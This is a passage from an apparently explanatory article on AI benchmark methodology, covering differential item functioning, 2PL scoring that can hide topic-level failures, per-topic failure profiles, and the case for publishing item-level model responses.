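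It is also unclear whether the low-DIF items test the same skills as the full benchmark. Zheng and Yang looked for replacements for the low-DIF items with closely matching skill profiles, but on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard they found them for less than 0.3% of the items by weight. They also had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar items with less DIF, and found no kind of content that reliably distinguished the two groups.

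A reversal doesn't show which order is right. An item with DIF, like the writing tasks that favoured girls, may measure a skill that belongs in the test, and removing it would then make the ranking worse. Zheng and Yang therefore don't claim that the low-DIF items are a better measure or recommend deleting the others. A benchmark builder can use the analysis to decide which items to read and to identify close rankings that readers should treat as ties.

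### Scoring without hiding the failures

Scoring with the 2PL also gives some items more weight than others. A model's answers affect its ability estimate only through the sum of the discriminations of the items it got right. In the example with X and Y, ten failures at unit conversion lower this sum by 10 × 0.4 = 4, about as much as failing three general items. A serious weakness in one topic may therefore have little effect on the score.

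This weighting seems to help rank models. In tests by Hofmann and colleagues, ranks predicted from 10 random items were off by 14.1 places with 2PL scores and 20.0 with plain accuracy. But a score that discounts unit conversion doesn't help users who need that skill. Benchmark builders can rank models by 2PL score and also report an unweighted count of failures on each topic, next to the number predicted from the model's ability and the items' difficulty.

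If models with the same ability as X and Y usually fail 3 of the 10 items in each topic, the report would look like this.

| | Total | Unit conversion, failed (expected) | Reading tables, failed (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 10 (3) | 0 (3) |
| Model Y | 70 | 0 (3) | 10 (3) |

Land and Bikel calculated a similar profile by estimating each model's ability on each part of their benchmarks and comparing it with that model's average. Reward models, which developers train to judge responses, did relatively well at comparing responses and worse on factual multiple-choice questions. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 on the ability scale, which is too small to notice in a total score, but they were consistent across the six reward models.

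### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is every model's answer to every item. Right-or-wrong results are enough to estimate difficulty and DIF, but finding a grading fault requires the full response. The prompt and the model's settings are also worth publishing, since a different prompt can change the result. OpenEval, the archive introduced in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, stores all of these and keeps the original question separate from the version the model received, which shows that publishing such data is practical. Other researchers can then use the data for analyses like Zheng and Yang's, which relied entirely on answers that others had released.

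One objection is that published items will end up in training data. OpenEval suggests holding some items back, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing after a fixed delay. These precautions are especially important for a disagreement set, because it is small and a developer could easily train a model to pass it. A second objection is the extra work. The models have already produced the answers, so the work is mostly converting, checking and storing them.

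The builder should also name the models in the reference population, with their families, developers and release dates, because the difficulty estimates depend on them. When Truong and colleagues looked for faulty questions in GSM8K, precision rose as they added more models and more developers. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and adding new models every quarter. A pool large enough for finding faulty questions may still be too small to give stable 2PL estimates or to compare model families.

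A benchmark should report the disagreement set and the failure profiles beside the total, with the number of runs behind each result. The evidence for these two proposals is much weaker. Land and Bikel's profiles describe answers they had already collected, and none of these studies tested whether a profile predicts a model's errors on new questions. None of them built a separate disagreement set and tested it on new models, either.

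A fair test would be to choose the disagreement set using one group of models and then run unrelated models on it. The set is worth building if a new model's results on it predict that model's failures on fresh questions better than its total score and the questions' shared difficulty do. If they don't, the disagreements are probably peculiar to the first group of models.
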